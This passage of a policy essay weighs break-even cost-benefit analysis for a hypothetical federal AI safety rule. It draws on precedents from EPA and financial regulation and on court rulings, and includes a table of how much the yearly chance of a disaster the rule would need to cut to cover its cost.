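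Missing numbers have not stopped agencies from issuing rules. Cecot and Hahn (2020) looked at 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018, and only 37 had numbers for at least some costs and some benefits. In the year to September 2004, agencies issued seven major homeland security rules costing $1.8 billion to $3.7 billion a year without a dollar estimate of their benefits. OMB called those benefits real but hard to quantify. It left the seven rules out of its ten-year totals, so those totals omit their costs as well as their benefits.

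In January 2026, EPA decided to stop putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles. The decision affects a large part of the estimated benefits of federal regulation. In OMB's ten-year totals, EPA's rules accounted for $44 billion to $234 billion of the yearly benefits, and a handful of rules on fine particles produced much of that. If an agency counts what companies pay for filters but puts no dollar value on the early deaths the filters prevent, a rule that once passed a cost-benefit test can fail it even though its effect on air quality is the same.

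Officials could tilt an AI rule's total in the same way, by refusing to price only the catastrophes or only the late cures.

### Is a rough number better than none?

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defends break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). Suppose a rule costs $141 million a year. If each death prevented is valued at $14.1 million, the rule has to prevent ten deaths a year to be worth its cost. Officials may be confident that it would prevent more than ten even if they have no idea whether it would prevent 50 or 500.

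The method helps much less when officials have no idea whether the true number is above or below the threshold. They can use it to work out what they would have to believe, but not whether to believe it. Catastrophic AI risk is close to that situation, although tests of what models can do provide some information.

Judges have not insisted on numbers. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a rule that collected data partly to help prevent financial crises, writing that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Sunstein (2018) thinks a rule costing $600 million could survive in court even if the agency could not say how much it reduced the risk of a crisis, though he would still want the agency to do a break-even analysis. But in 2011 the same court struck down the shareholder-voting rule, partly because the agency had neither quantified some costs nor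 explained why it couldn't. An AI agency should therefore explain in writing why it cannot estimate a probability.

Financial regulation is probably the closest precedent, because it also tries to prevent rare and very expensive events. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), Harvard law professor John Coates examined six financial rules and concluded that nobody could produce precise and reliable figures for their costs and benefits. For example, making banks hold more capital may slow lending and may prevent a crisis, but estimates of both effects come from disputed models of the whole economy. Coates feared that people would mistake guesses for measurements and that judges would use them to strike down good rules.

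Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who have argued for cost-benefit analysis of financial rules since 2013, reply that a regulator has to choose some level of bank capital anyway. That choice implies a value for preventing a crisis, and they think the regulator should state the value so that others can criticise it. They want agencies to agree on a standard cost for a crisis, much as they have standard values for preventing a death. They also expect the estimates to improve with practice, as estimates for environmental rules did.

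I think Posner and Weyl are right that an agency should state the value, and Coates is right that the numbers would prove little. Posner and Weyl's hope that practice will help applies mainly to compliance and delay, which an agency can measure once a rule is in force. It applies less to catastrophe, because economists have many past financial crises to study but no AI catastrophe, and a rule that worked would make one less likely.

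### Would weak numbers stop the rule?

Until recently, economic analysis probably did not determine whether a federal rule went ahead. Agencies withdrew about 6 per cent of rules during OIRA's review, and OIRA sent back less than 1 per cent, according to Dudley (2022). Hahn and Tetlock (2008) concluded that economic analysis had not had much impact on decisions. Agencies often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule. Companies challenge most large rules in court, but a typical administration wins about 70 per cent of the cases, and courts decide most of them on legal authority or procedure rather than economics.

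These figures may be a poor guide to 2027. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts still apply a separate test for arbitrary decisions, but judges who defer less to agencies on the law may also defer less on the economics. The ten-for-one order gives OIRA another reason to object to an expensive rule, unless the White House wants it.

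### What would the rule have to prevent?

For a rule that lowers the chance of a disaster, the break-even calculation is:

required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss from the disaster

To break even, a rule that costs $1 billion a year and guards against a $1 trillion disaster has to cut the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the rule has to cut the chance by 10 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for the reference rule, using the middle estimate of lost productivity wherever there is a delay.

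| What the cost includes | Yearly cost | $10bn disaster | $100bn disaster | $1tn disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance only, low case | $41m | 0.41 points | 0.041 points | 0.004 points |
| Compliance only, high case | $620m | 6.2 points | 0.62 points | 0.062 points |
| High case plus a one-month delay | $4.4bn | 44 points | 4.4 points | 0.44 points |
| The same plus the other priced rows, at their highest | $7.5bn | 75 points | 7.5 points | 0.75 points |
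| High case plus a three-month delay | $12.1bn | Impossible | 12 points | 1.2 points |

Someone can make the rule look easy to justify by leaving out forgone benefits, or impossible to justify by leaving out catastrophes.

A rule can't remove more risk than there is. If the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1 per cent without the rule, the 0.44-point cut needed to break even is 44 per cent of the risk. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, the rule has to remove 88 per cent. Below 0.44 per cent, even a perfect rule would cost more than the expected loss it prevented. So officials who use break-even analysis still have to consider how likely the disaster is.

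The rule could cover its $4.4 billion cost by reducing the risk of more than one kind of disaster. Cutting the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by 2 percentage points is worth $2 billion, and cutting the chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by 0.24 points is worth $2.4 billion. For larger disasters, the required cut is much smaller. At the health department's value for preventing a death, the loss of a million American lives comes to $14.1 trillion, so the rule would cover its cost by cutting the yearly chance of such a loss by about 0.03 points, or 1 in 3,200.

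Break-even analysis works best when the agency knows either the costs or the benefits, and here it knows neither. High-case compliance plus a one-month delay would cost from $1.2 billion to $22.6 billion a year across the slow and fast growth scenarios. To break even, the rule would therefore have to cut the annual probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.12 to 2.3 percentage points. The agency would have to compare each required cut with the risk in the same growth scenario.

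Nobody has measured how much the reference rule would reduce any of these risks. The most useful evidence would be how often required tests find a serious danger that the developer would otherwise have missed, and how often the developer then fixes it. An agency could start collecting both figures as soon as the rule took effect, long before it could observe a change in the number of disasters.
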